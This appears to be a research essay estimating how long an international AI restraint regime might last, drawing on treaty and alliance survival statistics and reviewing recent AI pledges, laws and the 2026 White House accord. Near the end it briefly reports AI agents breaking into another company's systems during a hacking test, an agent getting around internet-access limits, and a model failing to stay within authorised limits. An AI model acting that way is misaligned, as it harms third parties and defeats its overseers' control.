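The 260 alliances that ended or changed lasted 9.3 years on average, or about 2,400 alliance-years in total. The 27 still in force at the end of 2001 had each lasted at least twelve years, which brings the total to at least 2,700. The rate of violation was therefore at most about 3.8 per cent a year, and the combined rate of violation and renegotiation was at most 6.6 per cent. Leeds and Savun excluded pure non-aggression pacts, which would have been the closest match to a restraint regime.

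They also measured what made an early end more likely. A change of more than 10 per cent in either member's share of world power raised the yearly risk by 88 per cent, and a substantial change in either member's political system raised it by 53 per cent. In their model the two effects multiply, so both changes together would nearly triple the risk. A new alliance with an outsider more than tripled the risk, though the authors suspect that some governments looked for a new partner because they already wanted to leave the old one. Alliances between democracies and alliances that also covered non-military matters were less likely to end in violation.

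Duration was a poor guide to reliability. The alliances that members violated had lasted longer on average than the ones they fulfilled, because many fulfilled alliances had short, limited purposes. The same problem affects research on American agreements. A US president can make a commitment as a treaty, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which does not. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 and found that treaties were more durable. He argues that treaties signal a stronger commitment because winning the Senate's consent is politically harder. Koremenos (2019) disputes the use of duration as a measure of commitment. These data count an agreement as failed when it drops out of *Treaties in Force*, an official American list, but it may drop out only because its work is finished.

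### The thin evidence on arms control

Arms control has much less data. Uppsala University's database holds 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by type of oversight and finds that nearly 40 per cent had none. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues don't calculate a failure rate. Anyone who tried would find it hard to separate the effect of verification from the effect of the 1990s, because most verified agreements come from that unusually friendly period.

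In her master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) examined which features make arms control agreements last. She took 29 agreements that had entered into force and classed them as long if they had lasted more than 24 years. A lack of verification was associated with long life, but her classification makes this finding unreliable. All seven agreements she classed as short had entered into force in 1997 or later, so they were short because they were too recent to have passed 24 years by 2021, not because they had failed. She also counted an agreement as still in force if another had replaced it, so she classed START I as long even though it expired after fifteen years. Budlong acknowledges the problem of time and suggests that future researchers use a hazard model, which would properly account for agreements still in force.

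*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) gives the starting year and present status of 29 European agreements on conventional forces made since 1919, but not when they ended. Ten are still in force and one never took effect. This is enough for a rough estimate of the yearly failure rate. If that rate is a constant λ, an agreement made t years ago has a probability of exp(−λt) of still being in force, so λ can be fitted from the agreements' ages and present status. If replaced and suspended agreements count as ended, the best fit is about 1.6 per cent a year. This sample has the advantage of including the Second World War, which none of the eleven treaties above had to survive.

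### Linked failures and false precision

The 95 per cent ranges above assume that each failure is an independent event. The same American administration left the INF Treaty and Open Skies within two years, so those two exits are not fully independent. The large datasets have the same problem. In Schmidt's data, 350 of the 572 exits followed another country's exit from the same treaty. He restricted his main analysis to the 222 initial exits because one departure makes others more likely.

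A simple correction assumes that failures come in pairs. Four endings in 472 years then provide about as much information as two in 236. The estimate is still 0.85 per cent, but its range widens from 0.2–2.2 per cent to 0.1–3.1 per cent. At those rates, a regime's chance of lasting fifty years ranges from 22 to 95 per cent.

Survivals are also linked, because the 472 treaty-years all fall within the same 65 calendar years, in which no two great powers fought a full-scale war. If such a war had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, there would still be about an even chance of 65 years without one. A war could have ended several of the eleven treaties at once, which would have made the estimated failure rate much higher. Adding more treaties from the same period would not solve this problem.

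### Why a falling rate can be an illusion

The failure rate in a group of regimes can fall over time even if no regime in it is getting stronger. Records of old treaties can therefore easily seem to confirm that a regime's own failure rate falls with age, which might or might not be true. Suppose a hundred regimes begin together, fifty weak ones with a constant failure rate of 10 per cent a year and fifty strong ones with a constant rate of 0.5 per cent.

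| Years since the start | Weak regimes left | Strong regimes left | Average failure rate of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 18 | 48 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 7 | 45 | 1.7% |
| 50 | Fewer than 1 | 39 | 0.6% |

The average rate drops by almost nine-tenths because the weak regimes fail first. A population like this can also produce one of the falling rates used earlier. If each regime has a constant failure rate, and those rates are exponentially distributed across regimes with a mean of 4 per cent, the failure rate among the survivors after t years is exactly 1/(25 + t).

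If nobody can tell whether a regime is weak or strong, the forecast of how long it will last is the same whether age strengthens regimes or the weak ones merely fail first. Each year that it survives is a reason to think it is strong. The difference matters to people trying to preserve a particular regime. If age strengthens regimes, an expensive effort to get an AI agreement through its first twenty years will make it more likely to last afterwards. If the weak ones merely fail first, a weak agreement that reaches its twentieth year with outside help will be as weak as when it began.

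Lippert's list appears to contain such a mixture. Fifteen of its agreements date from 1919 to 1940, and four of those are still in force, covering Svalbard, the Åland Islands, the Aegean islands and the Turkish Straits. The list also includes four treaties limiting the size of navies, none of which outlasted 1939. Agreements on islands and straits seem to have been more durable from the beginning. But differences between regimes are not always the explanation. Leeds and Savun tested for differences between the alliances they studied, beyond the features they had measured, and found none.

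Helfer's data show the opposite pattern, with countries more likely to have left older treaties. By the end of 2004, 14 per cent of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949 had lost at least one member, compared with 3.5 per cent of all treaties concluded since 1945. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life". Older treaties have had more time to lose a member, which explains part of the gap. But 14 per cent in about 57 years is a rate of 0.26 per cent a year, and if that rate had applied to every treaty, about 6 or 7 per cent would have lost a member, rather than 3.5 per cent. Either treaties become easier to leave as they age, or those made in the 1940s were unusually prone to exits.

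### Estimating a share that never fails

Some regimes may never fail. Standard survival methods assume that everything in the sample fails eventually, as Williford (2021), in *Using the Proportional Hazards Cure Model to Improve the Study of International Relations*, points out. He recommends cure models, which medical statisticians developed for diseases from which some patients recover permanently. If p is the share of regimes that can fail and S(t) is the survival probability of those regimes, the share of all regimes still working after t years is

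p × S(t) + (1 − p)

The second term never shrinks, so the survival curve levels off at 1 − p instead of falling to zero. Estimating p is difficult because a surviving regime could be immune or could simply not have failed yet. The usual method starts with a guess, gives each survivor a probability of being immune, re-estimates the failure rate using those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge.

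Williford applies a cure model to civil wars, which recur in some countries but not in others, to test whether factors such as peacekeeping remove the risk of another war or only postpone it. For treaties, the same kind of model could in principle test whether inspections or a withdrawal clause affect the share of regimes that never fail or only the timing of failure in the rest.

The eleven treaties are only weak evidence for a cure model, in which some treaties are immune to failure. The estimated share surviving falls to 61 per cent by age 31, when the INF Treaty ended, and then stays level because no treaty in the sample has failed after that age. This pattern is consistent with about 60 per cent of such treaties being immune. But only six treaties have passed that age, and they have added only about 161 treaty-years since. At a constant failure rate of 0.85 per cent a year, there would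 be a 26 per cent chance of seeing no failures in that time.

The two explanations fit the past about equally well but imply very different survival rates in the long run. If 60 per cent of regimes are immune and the rest fail at 5 per cent a year, 63 per cent survive for fifty years and 60 per cent for a century. If all regimes fail at a constant 0.85 per cent a year, 65 per cent survive for fifty years and 43 per cent for a century, and all of them eventually fail.

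Williford warns that a large number of survivors may only mean that researchers have not watched for long enough. He thinks a cure model also needs a good theoretical reason to expect immunity. For a patient, the reason might be that surgery removed the whole tumour. The equivalent for a treaty would be that no member will ever again want what it forbids, which few governments can promise about a powerful technology.

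### Choosing a comparison for AI

The fairest way to choose a comparison is to decide which features matter before looking at which treaties lasted. An AI agreement would have to restrain rival great powers from building something that each of them expects to be valuable. Nuclear limits agreed between Washington and Moscow are the closest match with a long enough record, and eight such agreements have been in legal force:

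| Agreement | In force | Years to mid-2026 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement on missile numbers (SALT I) | 1972–1977 | 5.0 | Term ran out |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 29.7 | American withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31.2 | American withdrawal |
| Limit on underground weapons tests | 1990– | 35.6 | In force |
| Limit on nuclear explosions for civil purposes | 1990– | 35.6 | In force |
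| START I | 1994–2009 | 15.0 | Term ran out, successor 14 months later |
| 2002 warhead treaty | 2003–2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15.0 | Term ran out, no successor |

If only the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START count as failures, there were three failures in 175 treaty-years, or 1.7 per cent a year. SALT I and START I also expired before a binding successor was ready, and including them gives five failures, or 2.9 per cent a year. The two surviving agreements have had little to restrain, because they limit nuclear explosions and neither country has announced one since the early 1990s. Excluding these two agreements raises the estimates to 2.9 and 4.8 per cent.

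Someone who expects governments to treat AI as a shared danger could reasonably prefer a different comparison, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty is still legally in force, but it failed from the start to restrain the Soviet Union. An optimist might argue that a new AI agreement would benefit from what governments have learned since 1972. A pessimist would reply that AI is changing much faster than missiles did and that more countries, and some companies, could defect.

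A defensible range for the failure rate is about 1 to 5 per cent a year, and 2 or 3 per cent is a reasonable single guess. The bottom of the range is close to the estimate for all eleven treaties. The top is close to the estimate for American-Russian limits without the two testing agreements, and slightly above the maximum rate of violation in alliances. The range is partly a judgement, because the statistical uncertainty in each treaty estimate is larger than the differences between most of them. The rate could be well above 5 per cent if a regime has many capable members and one secret violation by any of them would be fatal.

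A regime with a yearly failure rate of 1 to 5 per cent has an 8 to 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If a safe way to build advanced AI is ten years away on average, the regime has a 67 to 91 per cent chance of lasting until then, by the bridge formula given earlier. If the average wait is fifty years, the chance is 29 to 67 per cent.

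## Did the durable regimes last because they cost little?

The failure rates estimated above weight every treaty equally, but some treaties forbid things that hardly any government wanted to do. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, bans military bases in Antarctica, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty stops countries that could build nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons ever made, from having them. If the longest-lived regimes lasted because their members gave up little, they are poor evidence about whether an agreement to give up powerful AI would last.

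### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, challenged scholars who had found that governments generally keep their treaty commitments without much threat of punishment. They imagined a school official who counts the mistakes made by two orchestras, one of which has cut its rehearsals by three-quarters. Both make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may be playing easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break.

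Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. In their example, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

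Much early nuclear arms control was shallow by this standard. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much deeper, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced.

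Lippert found a similar preference for shallow deals in the 29 European agreements he studied. The stronger side accepted a loss of relative military power in only seven of them. Relative power is an imperfect test of depth, because two equal rivals can both give up large build-ups and remain equal.

Deep cooperation is possible with enforcement. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost an owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

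Downs and colleagues wrote about compliance, not about how long treaties last, but three predictions about lifetimes follow from their argument:

- Shallow treaties should last whether or not anyone enforces them.
- Deep treaties without enforcement should be rare, and members should soon break them.
- A treaty should become more fragile if the cost of obeying it rises, and safer if the cost falls.

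### Ice, orbit, the seabed and the weather

The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 gave up military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica and set aside their territorial disputes there. The sacrifice fell mainly on the seven with territorial claims, especially Britain, Argentina and Chile, whose claims overlap. Yet the treaty survived the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, which lie outside the treaty area. Giving up minerals might have become a larger sacrifice. Members negotiated rules for mining in the 1980s, then banned it in 1991. Mining under the ice would still be extremely expensive, but from 2048 any voting member can call for a review of the ban.

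The Outer Space Treaty forbids weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to this in 1967, because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. Complying may mean giving up more today, because a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many of the satellites on which American forces now depend. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a weapon for this purpose. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

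Negotiators designed the Seabed Treaty to avoid a major sacrifice. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), a survey of attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times, describes a Soviet proposal to remove all military equipment from the ocean floor. The United States refused because it wanted to keep its sensors for tracking submarines. The final treaty covered only weapons of mass destruction, which both countries could carry more safely in submarines, and still can.

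Before it proposed a ban on weather warfare, the United States seeded clouds over South-East Asia from 1967 to 1972 to flood enemy supply routes, with doubtful results. The 1977 convention forbids hostile changes to the environment only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Members gave up a weapon that nobody had shown to work, though they could one day be giving up more if techniques for altering the climate improve.

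### Ozone and the arrival of substitutes

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerator and aerosol chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The cost fell on manufacturers, industries that used CFCs, and poorer countries that wanted cheap refrigeration. Downs and colleagues judged the protocol shallow, noting that most of the emissions cuts came before governments ratified it. They cited research suggesting that it mainly formalized reductions polluters were already prepared to make.

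But regulation may have partly caused the low cost. The American company DuPont stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when they seemed likely again. Once substitutes were available, governments could agree to end production altogether. Members also restricted trade with non-members and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

Even then, some producers found cheating worthwhile. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the scientists published their findings. The ozone regime fits the third prediction well, but it also suggests that a regime can lower the cost of compliance by creating a market for alternatives.

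### Countries that could have built the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the low-cost argument, because several countries with the skill and money to build them did not.

| Country | How close it came | What else influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory; discussed joint development with France and Italy in 1957–58 | NATO membership, American weapons on its soil, distrust among its neighbours |
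| Japan | Studied the option secretly in the late 1960s; now has about nine tonnes of separated plutonium at home | American protection, public opposition |
| South Korea | Began a secret programme in the early 1970s | American protection, and American threats to reduce it |
| Sweden | Did weapons research from the 1940s and could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s | No formal alliance; cost and doubts about military value |

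Japan has given up a real option by not building nuclear weapons. Its domestic plutonium would be enough for about a thousand bombs at 8 kilograms each, the figure the IAEA uses.

American protection explains much of the restraint in the first three cases. It gave these countries some of the security that a bomb would have provided, and South Korea risked losing it by continuing. Abstaining was therefore a sacrifice, but the United States offset part of it and punished defection. Downs and colleagues would expect a deep commitment to need this kind of support. But an alliance was not enough by itself, since Britain and France built nuclear weapons while in NATO.

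Sweden is better evidence that countries outside an alliance can also forgo nuclear weapons. It was officially neutral and near the Soviet Union, and its armed forces at first wanted a bomb. By the mid-1960s, many officers feared that a bomb would take money from conventional forces and make Sweden a target. Sweden also relied on informal Western help, so it had some protection. Its leaders had once thought the bomb valuable, but they studied it, changed their minds and gave it up.

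These reasons can weaken. South Korean polls have shown majorities in favour of a national bomb, and in 2023 the government repeated its promise not to build one as the United States offered it a larger role in nuclear planning. If several allies lost confidence in American protection at the same time, they would all be giving up more security by obeying the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Destroying chemical weapons

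The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy weapons they already had. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, and spent around $40 billion on its own stock. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong inspection system under the convention, in which a member can demand a visit to another at about 12 hours' notice and the host cannot refuse.

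The money spent on destroying chemical weapons makes the sacrifice look larger than it was. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the weapons were old, and some were leaking. The United States and Russia also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Russia received foreign money to help destroy its chemical weapons.

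But chemical weapons had some military value. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which restrict breathing and vision and make it harder to shoot accurately. Gas was worth more to Syria's government, which had no nuclear weapons and was fighting rebels who could not retaliate with gas. Investigators found that Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention. The low-cost argument predicts this pattern, in which the members that cheat are those for whom the weapon has more value.

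### Why some bans succeed and most never happen

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a weapon's military value most influences whether states want to restrict it. Governments weigh that value against what they call "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, civilian deaths and the danger of destabilising a crisis. Most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective. A medieval papal ban on crossbows failed because crossbows were effective. The 1995 ban on permanently blinding lasers has held partly because armies can still use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

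A weapon's military value does not always decide whether restraint lasts. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany refrained from using gas against each other because each feared retaliation and the rule was simple. They also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but that rule allowed attacks on military targets near cities. German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and restraint collapsed. Restraint is more likely to last when the limits are clear, compliance can be checked and few countries need to take part. Scharre and Lamberth find that a limit's legal status has little or no effect on whether it lasts.

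Rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though weapons are expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the problem of inspection. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country learns how to win a war. Suppose a government would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 1 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 80 per cent. If any inspection system with more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating would also reveal dangerous secrets, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

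Coe and Vaynman test this explanation on rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries:

- After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. That office had also hidden Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to it, but they might have helped the United States to overthrow him.
- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.
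- In the INF negotiations, the superpowers first considered inspections anywhere at any time, then settled for narrower ones. These included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of a permitted one.

In one model of arms control, a deal is possible however strong the temptation to cheat, as long as inspection reveals nothing of military use. This result seriously challenges the claim that restraint lasts only when states give up little. But the model leaves out states that would not have armed anyway, so it cannot explain the easiest treaties. In practice, when states give up little, inspection is often safe too. Antarctic Treaty members, for example, can let others inspect their stations because the stations contain little of military value.

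### Judging the cost before the outcome is known

If scholars conclude that a treaty demanded little because its members obeyed it, no evidence can count against the theory that members obey treaties because they demand little. Downs and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning. They acknowledge that the INF Treaty and the first START agreement required large cuts, but question how deep these really were because the Soviet political system was about to disappear. That doubt is reasonable for START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed months before the latter dissolved, but less convincing for the INF Treaty, which they signed in 1987 and which lasted 31 years.

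Contemporary estimates of what states would lose by accepting restraint help, but they can be badly wrong. Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, when many delegates thought them useful only for coastal defence. A ban would have seemed a small sacrifice then but become an enormous one by 1914. Similarly, the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it thought them of little use to a nuclear power, while the Soviet Union valued them enough to violate the later convention from its first day.

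Another check is to see whether countries outside a treaty did what it forbids. If they did, members were probably giving something up.

| Regime | In force | Did outsiders do it? | First serious violation by a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | 1961– | No | None known |
| Mass-destruction weapons in orbit | 1967– | No | None known |
| Mass-destruction weapons on the seabed | 1972– | No | None known |
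| Weather warfare | 1978– | No | None known |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | Yes, including India and Pakistan | About 1982 |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Yes, including China | 2008 (alleged) |
| Chemical weapons | 1997– | Yes, including Syria before it joined | 2014 |

The four regimes that outsiders also respected had no known serious violation in about 225 combined years. Members broke the other three after a combined 49 years, a rate of about 6 per cent a year, but only one of those three has legally ended in about 117 treaty-years, a rate of less than 1 per cent a year. The check is imperfect because the countries that most want a weapon are the most likely to stay outside. The ozone agreement can't be classified this way because every country joined it.

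Low cost therefore seems to be a better predictor of effective restraint than of formal survival, although three violations are too few for a precise rate. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States helps prolong broken agreements by hesitating to confront violators and continuing to comply itself.

### What restraint on AI would give up

A strict limit on AI would be costly by almost any of these measures. Companies would lose sales and investments in chips and data centres, and whole economies might grow more slowly. If unrestricted AI would raise a country's annual growth from 2 per cent to 3, restraint would leave the country about 9 per cent poorer after ten years than it could have been, and about 39 per cent poorer after fifty. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely, but any lasting effect would compound. Substitutes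 made restraint on CFCs cheaper over time, whereas restraint on AI could become more expensive each year.

The military advantage that states would give up by restricting AI is harder to estimate. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, because armed forces can use it for maintenance and planning as well as in weapons. They think a ban on all military AI would be impractical, though states might agree to prohibit particular uses.

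A broader ban could be easier to check but would sacrifice more civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman note that governments in the 1930s could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost civilian cars and lorries. A ban on large training runs would similarly spare inspectors from having to establish what each system was for, but it would also block civilian systems. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to limit a military competition without losing valuable civilian technology.

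Medicine and science would lose less if the limits applied only to the largest systems. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, which is below the 10²² at which the plan by Scher and colleagues would require approval. But more general systems might speed up research across many diseases, so a long halt could still lead to the deaths that Bostrom counts.

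Pessimists conclude that no great power would accept such losses for long. NIPP doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals, and many governments already see AI that way. An AI agreement would also fail the outsider check, because countries and companies outside it would almost certainly keep building AI. Judging by past treaties, some members would also break it secretly.

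An optimist could reply that restraint would require little sacrifice if governments feared AI enough. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which mainly threatens the enemy, a misaligned superintelligence would threaten the country that built it. A government that expected to lose control of such a system would give up nothing by not building it, and would need no threat of punishment to hold back. Wasil and colleagues expect the openness that governments accept in AI inspections to depend on how much risk they perceive. They also note that more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the danger of misalignment at a summit in Britain in 2023. But signing that statement required them to give up very little, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that governments did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them.

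A shared fear of catastrophe could sustain an agreement that requires large sacrifices, but only if governments also feared the steps leading to the catastrophe. A government might dread superintelligence but want every system just short of it, without knowing where the danger begins. Suppose each improvement in AI is worth 10 to a country, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500. If the government thinks the next improvement carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the gain, so it will go ahead. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is 15 and it will stop. Ten improvements at 1 per cent each would add up to a risk of nearly 10 per cent, although each one looked worthwhile.

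## How long restraints on AI have lasted so far

Companies and governments have restrained AI in small ways, through pledges, a presidential order and a few laws. Several have ended or slipped, none on a date its makers had planned.

| Restraint | Began | Ended or changed | Lifetime | Binding in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6.7 years | No |
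| American executive order | October 2023 | January 2025 | 1.2 years | Partly |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2.4 years | No |
| European duties for high-risk AI | Due August 2026 | Postponed in July 2026 | Not yet begun | Yes |

### Google, the American order and the European delay

In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for other technologies mainly meant to injure people. On 4 February 2025 it replaced its list of things it would not do with promises of human oversight and respect for international law. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that companies in democracies should work with governments on national security. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to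 American defence or intelligence work, so Google was giving up more by keeping its promise than it had in 2018.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models and to share safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to remove policies that held back American innovation in AI. He could end the order with a signature, whereas leaving the ABM Treaty had required six months' notice and a statement of reasons. The effect of revoking the order was limited because it had put very few binding limits on developers, according to Chatham House, a British think tank, and had never stopped anyone from training a model.

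The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported. The European Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Chatham House points to other pressures on the Union, including industry lobbying, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. The duties remain law, but they were postponed just as complying was about to cost companies money.

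### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said this implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

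Anthropic had meanwhile widened an exemption in the policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. The pledge therefore lasted 29 months, or 13 if the wider exemption counts as the failure.

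The thresholds were also hard to apply. According to Anthropic's published version history (2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming very difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

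Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition". A company that wants to keep selling its models has an obvious motive to blame circumstances. But the 2024 exemption had already made Anthropic's restraint depend on what its competitors did, so the company did not invent this explanation to justify the change.

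Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which it had introduced at what it called reasonable cost, but dropped its promises about future ones, whose cost was unknown. Stronger measures, including security against theft by foreign governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strict safeguards and relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

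Critics have been kinder to the change than might be expected. Williams and Freund disliked it at first, then decided that being honest about constraints was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would probably break. They also valued the new public risk reports, though the company largely writes and grades them itself. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomed the honesty but concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments.

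The change could spread to the eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken theirs. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Clauses like these let one careless company free all the others from their promises. Anthropic has also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar, so tying commitments to competitors' behavior could in principle also raise standards.

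### Restraints that held or tightened

The European delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Most large developers have agreed to follow a code of practice on how to comply. Chatham House considers the code vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it is not binding, although the duties it covers are binding. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it would impose a large fine on an American company over the US government's objections.

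American states have passed their own AI laws without waiting for Congress. New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An Illinois law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but it covers discrimination by employers who use AI rather than dangerous models. Both laws could be short-lived, because the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The proposal had not become law by July.

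The most disruptive recent restraint was OpenAI's, and no law required it. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to Axios. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the company paused most other work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

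OpenAI meant the pauses to be temporary, so the end of the August pauses was not a failure. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up sales. But the company lost fewer sales by waiting because it had begun offering an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before.

Anthropic also halted some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. It had not announced any such pause while its pledge was in force. Since April 2026, its policy has said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing, so outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

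### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary "Accord on Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it created no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
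2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a standard test, so each company can choose its own. It also does not commit companies to stop training at any level of danger, so a company could meet every requirement while building the most powerful system it could.

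The signatories met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date too. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

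The accord was only nine weeks old at the time of that meeting, so its survival until then is almost no evidence of how long it will last. The deadlines do allow an early test. A company that has not hired an auditor by January will have broken a promise that was cheap to keep and easy to check, which would be a bad sign for more expensive ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

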